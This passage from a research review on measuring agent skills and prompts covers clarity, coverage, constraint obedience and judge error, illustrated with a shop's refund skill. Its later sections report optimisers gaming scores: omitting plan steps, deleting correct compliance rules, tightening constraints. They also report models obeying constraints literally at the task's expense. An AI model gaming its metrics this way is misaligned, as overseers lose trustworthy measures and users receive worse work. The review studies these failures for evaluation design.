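The examples were a poor match for the task, so the results do not establish that too much detail is harmful. The examples showed gaps of one and two words, with answers such as "fox", but the real gaps were whole sentences. The prompt told the model to follow the examples, and a model that obeyed might well write too little. Hossain and colleagues suggest instead that the examples drew attention away from the story, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The effect also varied by model, with Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-small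 doing best on the most detailed prompt and four others, including Llama-3.3-70B, doing best on the shortest. Small differences between levels of detail deserve little weight, because the judge's scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.6 with those of two human raters.

*DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) found much larger gains. GPT-4 wrote 30 detailed reasoning tasks and removed details from each to make a moderately detailed version and a vague one. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 60% on the vague prompts to 83% on the detailed ones, and o3-mini's rose from 34% to 68%. Detail raised accuracy by 47 points on maths problems but only 2 on decision-making.

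Each category had six tasks, and another language model judged whether the answers were correct. More seriously, the vague versions may have lost information needed for the answer. For example, no model can work out the total if a maths problem no longer includes the price of a ticket. Nobody checked the rewritten tasks by hand, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from missing information.

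People often add detail to prompts with a checklist. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short raw prompts with checklist versions that specified a role or rules, the context and the answer format. In another condition, the model asked clarifying questions first. Three people each ran one system (ChatGPT, Claude or Grok) and scored its answers out of 8 for completion, correctness, compliance and clarity. Over 24 trials per condition, the checklist prompts averaged 7.50, compared with 6.67 for clarifying questions and 5.67 for raw prompts. The scorers knew which kind of prompt produced each answer.

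The biggest gain was in coding, from 4.67 to 7.83. One raw coding prompt was "Generate code for user input." The checklist version asked for a Python program that tests whether a string is a palindrome, ignoring spaces and letter case. This is a different request, and it's much easier to tell whether an answer meets it. The checklist prompts also used fewer tokens on average, 683 versus 962, but two very long answers to raw coding prompts account for about 41% of all the raw tokens.

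The results are still useful to anyone who writes prompts. Someone who wants a palindrome checker should ask for one in the prompt. But this improves the prompt by adding information, and if a judge credits it under clarity, the author won't know whether to rewrite the existing sentences or add new ones.

### Wording and length

Testing whether wording matters requires keeping the content the same. Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for a software engineering task in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*. Five small open models classified each of 625 software requirements as describing either something a system does or a quality such as security or speed. The prompts defined the two categories, and the researchers had a language model paraphrase 100 pairs of definitions to vary linguistic features such as sentence length, producing 9,000 variants.

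A statistical model with 124 linguistic features accounted for 38% to 42% of the variation in performance between prompts. Definitions with many compound nouns, long words and conjunctions tended to do worse. Motger and colleagues therefore recommend "requirements about system quality" over "system quality requirements", and several short statements over one long list. Variety of vocabulary made no difference, so replacing a repeated term with a synonym doesn't help. Longer definitions also tended to do worse, but length, sentence count and word length predicted almost nothing without the other features. The researchers treat length as a sign of dense writing rather than the cause of worse performance.

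Similar features make text harder for people to understand, so this is some of the better evidence that writing for human readers also helps models. However, much of the dense language consisted of terms from a technical standard, such as "maintainability" and "portability", in lists of up to 23 items. The definitions may have failed because they covered too much rather than because of their grammar. Variants of the same original pair also probably appeared in both the training and test data, which would help the statistical model recognise good and bad originals. The study also covered only one task.

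The simple Flesch score is a worse predictor. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) compared the Flesch scores of finance exam questions that three GPT models answered correctly with those of questions they answered incorrectly, and found almost no difference between the medians. The paper concludes that simpler wording is unlikely to help. This goes too far, because the paper compared different questions, not two versions of the same question. A plainly worded question may test a harder point of finance.

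Prompt length can also distort comparisons between different prompts, as *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows. The study used 10,000 prompts, each with answers from four models that GPT-4 had rated from 1 to 10. Prompts with more varied vocabulary, measured as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, got better answers (rank correlation +0.257). But this ratio falls as a text gets longer, because words like "the" repeat, and longer prompts in this collection got worse answers. Controlling for word count reduced the correlation to +0.024. For another 2,000 prompts, where humans rated the answers, it reduced the correlation from +0.150 to −0.017.

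Length may itself reflect task difficulty, since people probably write longer prompts for harder tasks. Clarity scores could reflect difficulty too. If a judge prefers short skills, and short skills tend to be for easy jobs, clarity scores will correlate with good results even if clearer wording doesn't improve those results. A team can reduce this risk by controlling for length, but comparing two versions of the same skill on the same tasks is better.

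Zhang, Lin and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to predict the quality of the answers from the prompt alone. On 500 prompts, its predictions had a rank correlation of about zero with the actual ratings. It did no better than chance at telling prompts in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a stronger judge with a detailed rubric might do better. In *SkillEval*, measures of clarity are among the scores that correlate strongly with gains in pass rate.

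### Clarity for the people who maintain instructions

Clearer wording would be worthwhile even if it never changed an agent's results, because people have to review and edit instructions. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied 2,303 instruction files for coding agents from 1,925 software projects. Unlike skills, these files load in full at the start of every session. The median Flesch scores were 42 for Claude Code files, 44 for GitHub Copilot and 51 for OpenAI Codex, which count as difficult or fairly difficult to read. Technical names and commands probably lower these scores somewhat, though a developer may find a long file name easy to read.

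Developers edited the files often, usually making small additions and seldom deleting anything. A file that grows this way can easily acquire a rule that contradicts an older one. The researchers argue that if instructions are hard to read, developers may change them incorrectly and agents may then act in unintended ways. This risk is plausible, but they did not measure how often it happens. At the shop, a new manager who thinks the £200 limit applies to each item might add an example with a £300 refund, which would contradict the limit already in the skill.

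Accuracy on test tasks does not measure this benefit, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures leave out readability. An optimiser that accepts any rewrite with a higher score may therefore produce a skill that works today but that nobody at the shop can safely edit. The manager could guard against this by accepting only clear rewrites, instead of counting clarity as part of the score. Before a rewrite replaces the current version, two colleagues would apply it by hand to a few awkward emails. If they disagree about what it requires, the wording needs more work, even if the agent's scores have gone up.

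## Coverage: whether an instruction says enough

Replacing "Handle errors appropriately" with an order to stop and pass the email to a person does more than clarify the refund skill. It adds something the agent needs to know. Coverage is the share of a task's needs that an instruction meets, so it is a relation between a text and a list:

coverage = needs the text meets ÷ needs on the list

The score therefore depends on who writes the list. If the support manager lists only what the four original rules require, the refund skill covers 4 needs out of 4. A language model asked for a fuller list might add six more: dealing with an order system outage, handling a disputed charge, greeting the customer by name, thanking them, checking the spelling, and signing off with the shop's name. The same skill would then cover 4 out of 10. Instructions for the first two additions could prevent serious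 mistakes, while a good model would probably do the other four without being told. All six still count equally unless someone sets weights.

### Steps, cases and promises

Coverage of steps means that the text includes the actions an ordinary run requires. The refund skill includes a step for checking the order date but none for deciding whether a refund is due. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses a judge to check customer-support skills for gaps such as missing steps, unclear completion conditions and missing verification requirements. The refund skill also has no requirement to verify that the person writing placed the order. The judge also marks down rules stated too broadly, which can seem to cover a case they handle badly.

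Coverage of cases is whether the text tells the agent what to do in the different situations it may meet, including failures. Skill authors tend to describe when to use a skill more often than what to do if it fails. All 180 skills in *From Registry to Repository* (2026) define their scope, but only some give the agent a fallback for a failed step. A judge can mistake a mention of errors for a plan to handle them. To prevent this, Kevin and colleagues ask whether a skill describes specific failures and how the agent should respond to each, so a skill that only mentions error handling in general terms fails the check.

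Coverage of promises is whether the instructions deliver what the skill's description offers. The refund skill's description tells the agent to use it when a customer disputes a charge, but none of its four rules covers how to handle the dispute. An agent that opens the skill for a customer who paid twice will find nothing about duplicate payments. Similar mismatches are common. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) reports 1,182 manually confirmed inconsistencies across 575 skills and concludes that they don't necessarily create risks when an agent uses the skill. For example, a capable agent may notice the duplicate payment and handle it sensibly without instructions.

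### Word overlap, judges and generated tasks

The simplest way to measure coverage of promises is to count how many words from the description reappear in the instructions. *SkillCT* combines five such measures, including shared words, shared pairs of words and whether the section headings use terms from the description. On the refund skill, a word count would show that "charge" never appears in the rules. But the manager could raise the score by adding "Handle any disputed charge correctly", which tells the agent nothing, while a useful rule about "duplicate payments" might not raise it. Overlap scores can also be far too low. *SkillCT*'s score averaged 0.57 on skills that annotators gave 0.92.

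A judge can recognise the same idea in different words. In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) have a model read a skill written by people and the log of an agent that used it successfully. The model extracts key points, which are the smallest pieces of knowledge that the agent relied on. The judge then marks each key point as mentioned, missing or contradicted in another skill, counting a vague or partial mention as missing. Coverage is the share of key points marked as mentioned.

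Judges disagree about what counts as covered even when the list of criteria is fixed. Rao and Callison-Burch (*Autorubric*, 2026) scored reports by AI research systems against 931 criteria written by experts. These scores measure coverage of an output rather than an instruction, but the calculation is the same, with criteria weighted from 1 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the reports from OpenAI's system an average score of 0.62, while Gemini 3 Flash gave them 0.77.

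The third method is to generate tasks that exercise each part of the skill and see whether the agent can do them. This costs more, but it can reveal that a rule is present and still doesn't work. *SkillOptimizer* uses generated tasks to improve skills when no real tasks or answer keys are available. It works in three stages:

1. It splits the skill into subskills and arranges them in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows never lead back to where they started.
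2. It writes prompts from the structure of the graph, so that together they cover the subskills.
3. It runs repeated cycles of optimisation to improve each subskill.

For the refund skill, the graph might start with looking up the order and then branch into ordinary refunds and disputed charges, with both branches leading to the reply. A generated email from a customer who paid twice would send the agent down the disputed-charges branch, where it would find no instructions. Ordinary test emails might never reach that branch.

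*SkillOptimizer* applied the method to 192 skills for 83 tasks, and agents from three model families had higher pass rates with the revised skills than with the originals. The optimiser never sees the downstream tasks or their tests, so the improvement cannot come from fitting the skills to the tests. The method builds its graph from the skill, so its list of needs may omit something the skill never mentions, such as a legal right to return faulty goods.

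### When agents have to find their own skills

A skill's instructions can fully cover its stated purpose and still not cover the user's task. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, using 84 tasks from *SkillsBench*, which provides skills that people selected for each task. Some of these skills nearly give the solution. The skills for a task about finding flood days at river stations name the service that supplies water levels, give the address of the flood thresholds and include code for counting the days.

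The researchers made the setting more realistic in stages. They first told the agent to load all the curated skills, then let it decide which to load. Next, the agent had to search a collection of about 34,000 public skills with the curated ones mixed in. Finally, they removed the curated skills from the collection. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
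|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, agent told to load them | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Curated skills, agent decides | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Agent searches, curated skills included | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches, curated skills removed | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

In the last search setting, skill lift was only 3 points for Claude and slightly negative for the other two models. Poor coverage was not the only cause, since Claude loaded all of the curated skills in only 49% of runs even when it was given them. Adding irrelevant skills to the curated set reduced that share to 31% and the pass rate to 43.5%.

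To measure coverage, GPT-5.4 rated each set of retrieved skills from 1 to 5 for how relevant they were and how well they collectively covered the task. With the curated skills in the collection, the three agents' average ratings ranged from 3.83 to 4.01. Without them, the averages ranged from 3.31 to 3.49. Ratings fell by about half a point, while the pass rate fell by 14 points for Kimi but less than 2 points for Claude. The rating is also a poor guide to whether skills help at all. Kimi's final set averaged 3.31, above the middle of the scale, yet Kimi did worse with those skills than with none.

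Liu and colleagues found the rating more useful for predicting when rewriting would help. To rewrite the skills, the agent attempted a task, judged its own attempt without seeing the tests, and combined the useful parts of the retrieved skills into new ones. This raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the curated skills were in the collection, but lowered it from 38.4% to 37.9% when they were not. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of agents, the retrieved skills had coverage ratings of about 4, and rewriting raised all three models' pass rates by 4 to 6 points. The researchers conclude that rewriting makes relevant knowledge more useful but does not supply knowledge that is missing. Kimi was an exception on *SkillsBench*, where rewriting lowered its pass rate by 7 points in the higher-rated setting and raised it by 3 in the lower-rated one.

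They also tried rewriting each skill without showing the agent the real task. As in *SkillOptimizer*, a model made up test requests and used the results to improve the skill. The pass rate rose in four of six comparisons and fell in two, with changes ranging from −1.0 to +4.9 points. Generated tasks can evidently help, but knowing the actual task usually helps more.

### Coverage, steps and results

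*SkillLearnBench* separates three things that a pass rate combines: what the skill's text contains, what the agent does, and whether the result passes a test. Six language models wrote skills for 20 tasks using four methods, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used each skill on several versions of its task. In the first method, the model wrote the skill in a single pass. In the second, it revised the skill after an attempt at the task. In the third, it received hints from a teacher model that could see the human-written skill. In the fourth, it followed Anthropic's skill-creator. A judge scored the agent's steps by comparing them with those of a successful run.

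| Source of the skill | Text coverage | Agent's steps | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | n/a | 70.2 | 10.2% |
| Single pass | 37.3 | 75.2 | 30.4% |
| Revision after an attempt | 36.6 | 74.9 | 31.1% |
| Hints from a teacher | 40.1 | 74.5 | 27.5% |
| Skill-creator | 41.1 | 75.3 | 27.3% |
| Written by people | 92.8 | 84.5 | 74.5% |

Ranking the four methods by coverage gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by tasks passed, but the differences are small, so this is weak evidence against the value of coverage. Across the 24 combinations of method and model, however, coverage and tasks passed had a correlation of about 0.46. Skills with more of the key points therefore tended to work better, though coverage left most of the variation unexplained. The score for the agent's steps had almost no correlation with tasks passed (0.04), partly because it varied so little.

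The skills written by people did far better on every measure, but they had an advantage on coverage because the key points came from them. The list of key points also omits useful things that those people didn't write down. In one task, the agent had to count objects in a video by matching them against sample images. The teacher's hints led to skills with the lowest coverage, 49%, and the highest pass rate, 53%. Skills from the other three methods covered 55% to 70% of the key points and passed 20% of the time. They described the right procedure, but the example that Zhong and colleagues examine left the agent to choose how close a match had to be. The teacher's version gave a threshold that worked, but this earned no credit because it wasn't on the list.

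An agent can also fail when its instructions have high coverage and it follows them. For a lake-temperature simulation, skills written with skill-creator covered 66% of the key points, and the agent's steps matched the successful run more closely than they did with the human skills. Yet the agent passed only 17% of the time, compared with 80% with the human skills. The human skills included code for searching through settings and calculating the error, whereas the generated ones described this work and left the agent to improvise it. Checking only whether a skill mentions each step would miss this difference.

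### Whether coverage makes instructions too long

Adding a sentence to a skill can raise its coverage but cannot lower it, unless the sentence contradicts something. Maximising coverage therefore favours adding text over deleting it. Microsoft's *SkillOpt* warns that skills already grow longer and drift with each rewrite, and that a reasonable-looking revision can make the agent's work worse.

Some evidence suggests that length itself does harm. Li and colleagues grouped their tasks by skill length and found that skills raised pass rates by 19.0 points in the shortest group, 21.5 in the next, 14.5 in the third and 0.7 in the longest. However, the longest group had only five tasks, and harder tasks may need longer skills. *SkillReducer* (2026) instead compared versions of the same skills. It classified over 60% of the text in the bodies of public skills as non-actionable, and its condensed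 versions were 39% shorter and scored 2.8% higher for quality.

How a skill is shortened also seems to matter. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, ran a small model on 40 tasks and got a 42.5% pass rate with the original skills. The rate was 44.2% when a program deleted some sentences and kept the rest word for word, 37.5% when a language model restated the skills more briefly in plain text, and 29.2% when it restated them in a structured format. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a model that restates a rule could easily drop a detail whose purpose isn't obvious. *SkillReducer* also has a model restructure skills, but it checks that the new version is faithful and corrects failures. Saving money is a poor reason to shorten a skill, since none of Xu and Wu's shorter versions cost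 less to run. The skill was a small part of what the agent read, and providers charge less for repeated text.

The usual reply to the objection is to score conciseness as well as coverage, so that padding loses marks. When *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for seven signs of a good skill, the list included both completeness and conciseness. *SkillCT* also scores both. After an optimiser raised the overall *SkillCT* score, completeness rose from 0.81 to 0.90 and conciseness from 0.857 to 0.864, although the agents' average input grew by about 4%. The skills could grow without losing marks because this conciseness score mainly penalises repetition and empty lines and rewards adequate length. The agents also completed more tasks, so the extra text was probably useful, but the conciseness score would not have penalised useless text that avoided repetition.

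Suppose a judge applies a stricter criterion to three versions of the refund skill, using the list of ten needs. The first version has the original four rules. The second adds instructions for a failed order system and a disputed charge. The third also tells the agent to greet the customer, say thank you, check the spelling and sign off. The marks are invented and out of 10.

| Version | Coverage | Concision | Equal weights | Concision counts double |
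|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four rules | 4 | 10 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Two useful additions | 6 | 8 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Two useful and four needless additions | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.7 |

The manager should want the second version, but no weighting of coverage and concision ranks it first. If each added line raises coverage about as much as any other line, and lowers concision about as much, a weighted average favours adding either every line or none. If the judge were slightly more lenient and gave the second version 9 for concision, that version could win, but only if concision made up between half and two-thirds of the total weight. The two criteria fail here because neither measures how much a line helps the agent.

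A better test of concision is to delete a line and see whether the agent's work gets worse. The replies would probably stay the same without the line about greetings, so the manager could cut it. Deleting the line about the order system would change nothing on ten ordinary emails, so to test that line the manager would have to switch the system off for some of the runs. A list of cases helps to design tests like this. Testing all ten lines on ten emails, with three attempts per email, would take 300 runs, plus 30 with the full skill.

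## Constraint obedience: whether the model does what it was told

Constraint obedience is how often a model does what its instructions require. Each requirement is a constraint, whether it applies to the output or to the steps behind it. For example, the refund skill tells the agent to keep replies under 120 words, so a coverage check would count that need as met, but the agent may still write 140. How often the model obeys depends on the model as well as the wording, so the support manager cannot work it out by reading the SKILL.md. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the related point that reviewing only the changed prompt cannot replace testing the system that uses it.

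Keeping the prompts the same shows the effect of the model. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check. In *DIAL* (2026), five open models met every constraint in 61.7% to 83.4% of IFEval prompts. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) reports 81.3% for GPT-4o and 93.5% for GPT-5.

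The wording of the constraints also affects compliance. *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two older open models on 500 tasks, with and without an explicit list of the constraints. The list raised both models' average compliance, as scored by a judge, from about 82% to about 91.5%. It mostly repeated requirements already in the tasks, but it also gave the models the exact criteria the judge would check.

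Models sometimes meet a constraint by accident. When the *DIAL* researchers left the constraints out of the prompts, the models still met them about 10% of the time. An agent would meet the £200 limit by accident much more often if most of the shop's orders cost less than that, so the manager should measure obedience on emails that give the agent a chance to break the rule. Han and Kim (2026) did this in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* To test a rule about admitting that a question has no answer, they removed the supporting evidence from 150 of their 450 test questions.

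### What code can check

IFEval has 25 types of constraint, including word limits, a set number of bullet points, required or forbidden words, and a ban on commas. Zhou and colleagues left out requests such as "write with a funny tone" because people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer complies.

Even simple checks can give the wrong result. If a prompt asks for an email ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a program that looks for an exact match will fail the email because of the formatting symbols. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one. Under the loose score, an answer passes if it meets the constraint after the program removes bold and italic markers, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. This allows for an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but an answer over the word limit can also pass if removing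 a line makes it short enough.

A program that searches for amounts above £200 can't reliably check the refund skill's limit, because it would flag "we cannot refund £250" and miss "we will refund the full price". Rule 4 needs a program to confirm that the cited clause exists and then a judge to decide whether it applies. Han and Kim's program similarly checks that each source the model cites was among the documents it received, but not that the source supports the answer.

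Researchers mostly use judges to check constraints on tone, style and relevance. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses the FollowBench test for constraints that code cannot verify, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The InfoBench test breaks each instruction into yes-or-no questions for the judge. When Purpura and colleagues checked their InfoBench judge on 100 prompts, two people agreed with each other 96% of the time, but the judge agreed with one only 81% of the time and with the other only 79%. *RubricEval* (2026) found considerable differences in accuracy between judge models. It makes sense to use code wherever it works and to report judged constraints separately, so that a change in the judge does not look like a change in obedience.

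### Two rates

There are two usual ways to turn these checks into a rate:

share of constraints met = constraints met ÷ constraints checked

share of outputs meeting all = outputs that meet every constraint ÷ outputs checked

On IFEval in 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the constraints, and 76.9% of its answers met all of theirs. The gap is modest because each prompt has only a few constraints, but skills often have more. If a model has a 95% chance of meeting each of ten constraints, and failures are independent, its chance of meeting all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

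| Number of constraints | Each met 95% of the time | Each met 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 4 | 81% | 96% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

For 95% of outputs to meet all ten constraints, the model would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

Failures are often not independent. With ten constraints, each met 95% of the time, the share of perfect outputs could be anywhere from 50%, if no output ever breaks two rules, to 95%, if the same outputs break all of them. In Han and Kim's results, for example, many responses reached the length limit before giving an answer, and each of these counted as breaking every requirement on the answer's content.

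The two rates must therefore come from the same individual outputs. In the earlier table of invented marks, version A of the refund skill met the four rules in 6, 10, 9 and 8 of its ten replies. It met 82.5% of the constraints, but anywhere from three to six replies could have met all four. Customers receive whole replies, so the manager should care more about the share of replies that meet every rule. The share of constraints met is more useful for finding which rule needs work.

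### From IFEval to IFBench

By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. They built IFBench, which has 58 new types and 300 prompts based on real users' requests. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench.

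The researchers also chose difficult constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, so the lower scores do not prove overfitting. Their training experiments are better evidence of it. A model trained on constraints with one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, consistently did worse on another range, such as 1 to 20, than a model trained on that second range. Obedience still carries over to new constraints to some extent. Training on IFEval's constraints and 29 others raised one model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its score on IFBench, whose constraints were not in the training data, from 25.5 to 44.6.

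Scores have since risen a lot. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranked Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. Generally capable models do not always do well on IFBench. In May, Ai2 (2026), the institute that created it, reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.9% for GPT-5.5, but only 54.3% to 58.6% for three Claude models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis' overall index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that labs put more effort into training for coding and tool use, which rarely improves instruction following.

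Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints can seem contrived, so a model that scores low on IFBench may still obey a 120-word limit. Tests with rubrics written by experts are closer to ordinary requests. One such test, AdvancedIF (2025), has more than 1,600 prompts, including long conversations. According to *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the leading models scored only about 75% on it.

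### Obedience and success in agents

IFEval and IFBench check a finished answer, but a skill also tells an agent how to do the work. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, score an agent's log on four aspects of using skills:

- Selection is whether the agent opened the right skills and no others. The score is twice the number of right skills opened, divided by the number opened plus the number needed. An agent that needs only the refund skill but also opens one for exchanges gets 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.
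- Following is the weighted share of key steps that the agent completed, with half credit for partial completion. A step earns nothing unless the log contains evidence of it, so an agent can't get credit just by claiming to have checked the order date.
- Composition is whether the agent did dependent steps in the right order and passed results from one to the next.
- Reflection is whether the agent visibly checked its work before finishing.

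A separate test measures task success, which does not count towards these scores. The researchers chose tasks that agents rarely complete without a skill. They ran 50 test cases twice, first with only the right skills available and then with five distractors added, three of which looked relevant but did not apply. The table shows the percentages without and with the distractors.

| Agent | Tasks passed | Selection | Following | Composition | Reflection |
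|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88 → 80 | 100 → 90 | 87 → 77 | 100 → 90 | 90 → 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 → 76 | 100 → 96 | 80 → 72 | 97 → 93 | 100 → 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 → 70 | 98 → 78 | 73 → 83 | 83 → 90 | 90 → 70 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 → 8 | 80 → 44 | 40 → 37 | 45 → 41 | 64 → 38 |

Gemini passed only one task fewer with the distractors, but its selection score fell by 20 points, a drop that is not visible in the pass rate alone. It is impossible to tell from these averages how many tasks models passed by accident, but passing clearly does not always depend on following a skill, since GPT-5.5 passed 24% of the tasks with no skills.

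A training experiment gives stronger evidence that a run can pass despite bad habits. Zhu and colleagues trained two small models on logs of successful runs and tested them on new kinds of task. When they used every run that had passed, the smaller model's pass rate went from 8% to 6% and the larger one's from 14% to 18%. When they used only passing runs with a combined process score of at least 0.95, the rates rose to 24% and 32%. When they left the criterion for following key steps out of the filter, the rates were only 10% and 16%. Each test case counts for 2 points, so the smaller model's drop from 8% to 6% was a single case, while the difference between 6% and 24% was nine. The passing runs evidently included many that were poor examples to copy.

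This is another reason to score obedience and task success separately. If the refund agent guesses the order date correctly, the customer gets the right refund, but the next guess may be wrong.

### Conflicts and obedience to the letter

Some constraints cannot be met together. IFEval excludes illogical combinations from its prompts, such as a request for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. Skill authors can create similar conflicts without noticing. If the shop's manager adds a rule to quote the relevant clause in full, and one clause is 130 words long, no reply that cites it can also stay under 120 words. The obedience rate then cannot reach 100%, and rewording the two rules won't change that. The manager has to say which rule takes priority, and the scoring has to follow the same order.

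A constraint can also conflict with the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that never uses a word twice. Many models write a usable recipe and break the constraint, but models trained heavily to obey constraints tend to follow it and write an unusable recipe. One such model was asked to solve a maths problem about the price of flowers in at least 972 words, with certain keywords and some highlighted text. It repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never worked on the problem.

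This was part of a wider loss of quality. Training on code-checked constraints lowered the same model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. The researchers then changed the reward so that an obedient answer earned extra only if a second model rated it highly, and lost some of its reward otherwise. This brought AlpacaEval 2 back to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell from 44.6 to 30. These experiments trained models rather than changing their prompts, but optimising a prompt for obedience rate alone also rewards obedience regardless of answer quality. The refund skill could score perfectly with short replies that cite the right clause without answering the customer's question.

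### When the optimiser can edit the constraints

Suppose the judge takes its constraints from the current SKILL.md. Version A's replies met 33 of 40 constraints, or 82.5%. If the optimiser deletes the rule about checking the order date, the same replies meet 27 of 30, or 90%. If it also raises the word limit to 300, they probably meet 28 of 30, or 93%. Customers get the same replies, but the agent is no longer told to check the date.

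Optimisers can find such shortcuts without being told about them. In *Win by Silence*, Manchuliantsau (2026) had a language model revise 26 business plans to raise a score based on each plan's costs, chances of success and final value. A plan that left out a necessary step avoided that step's cost and risk but kept the final value. The model found higher-scoring plans with missing steps in 21 of the 26 cases. The same incentive to omit things exists when the text being optimised is a prompt rather than a business plan. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a prompt optimiser that deleted correct compliance rules to match a wrong label.

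The remedy is to keep the list of constraints outside the text being optimised and score every version against it. Deleting a rule from the skill then raises the score only if the replies comply better with the full list. In Purpura and colleagues' method, the optimiser can rephrase, split, merge or reorder the constraints in the prompt, but the judge's questions stay the same. Average compliance rose by about 5 points, but the program kept the best-scoring of several attempts, so part of the gain may be luck.

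A fixed list can still be corrected, as long as the optimiser does not control it. *SkillCoach* lets a model refine a rubric by adding evidence requirements or examples of failure. A program rejects any change that edits the key steps, alters the weights, removes one of the four aspects or interferes with the test of success. If the shop raises its refund limit, the manager should change the list and rescore the old and new versions of the skill.

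When the list of constraints used for scoring is fixed, an optimiser no longer gains by loosening a rule, but it can still raise the score by tightening one. Singhal and colleagues tested optimisers on 148 difficult IFEval prompts and scored the results against the original constraints. An optimiser called TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", which leaves a margin for miscounting. In another case, a 300-word limit became 200 words. A judge flagged changes that gamed the criteria in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from the researchers' own method. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the exact rates are doubtful. At the shop, a 60-word limit would keep replies short but leave little room to explain a refusal.

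The list also has to include every requirement that matters, as Han and Kim's study shows. They gave the optimisers TextGrad, GEPA and MIPROv2 a score that counted only correct answers. The prompts also told the model to return a single JSON object (a format that programs can read) "and nothing else". The optimisers kept the key phrases of this and the other unscored requirements in 61 of 63 cases, so checking the rewritten prompts for deleted rules would have found almost nothing missing.

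On questions that required combining several facts, the new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object. Correct answers rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%, depending on the optimiser, but between 14% and 47% of responses reached the 200-token limit before giving an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, every response included an answer, and the model obeyed the rules on citations, length and unanswerable questions about as well as before. Many responses still began with reasoning, which would break any program that expected only JSON.

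About 90% of the original prompt's outputs broke the JSON rule, mostly by adding formatting marks that a program can easily remove. The optimised prompts' outputs broke it less often but in a more damaging way, which a simple obedience rate would not have shown.

Han and Kim then gave zero to any output that broke a requirement. With GEPA, the share of outputs in valid JSON rose from 19% to 74%, but correct answers fell by 6 points. With TextGrad, it rose from 64% to 78%, but correct answers fell by 14 points. MIPROv2 returned the original prompt every time, and the researchers did not establish why. They also tried rejecting any prompt with a net increase in violations of any requirement. On the same questions, this rule rejected all 21 candidates, and the gain in correct answers disappeared. In three runs, even the original prompt failed the rule on a retest, because one or two results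 had changed by chance. A rule this strict needs either some tolerance for chance or many more test cases.

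## How automated judges err on fixed texts

Chance is only one source of error in a judge's scores. A judge may pass replies that it should fail, or change its verdict when two replies swap places. Such errors are easiest to study on a fixed set of texts that no optimiser is changing, because people can mark the same texts for comparison. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite an analysis of papers on language generation, which found that fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly checked it against people.

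### Four measures of agreement

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) gives an example in which a judge scores four research articles five times each on a scale of 1 to 4.

| Article | Expert's score | Judge's five scores | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| C | 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.8 |
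| D | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

Seven of the 20 scores match the expert's, so exact agreement is 35%. Mean absolute error, the average distance from the expert's score in either direction, is 0.8 points. Rank correlation measures only how closely the order of the scores matches the expert's. It is 0.51 for the 20 separate scores but 1, the maximum, for the four averages, even though only article B's average is correct.

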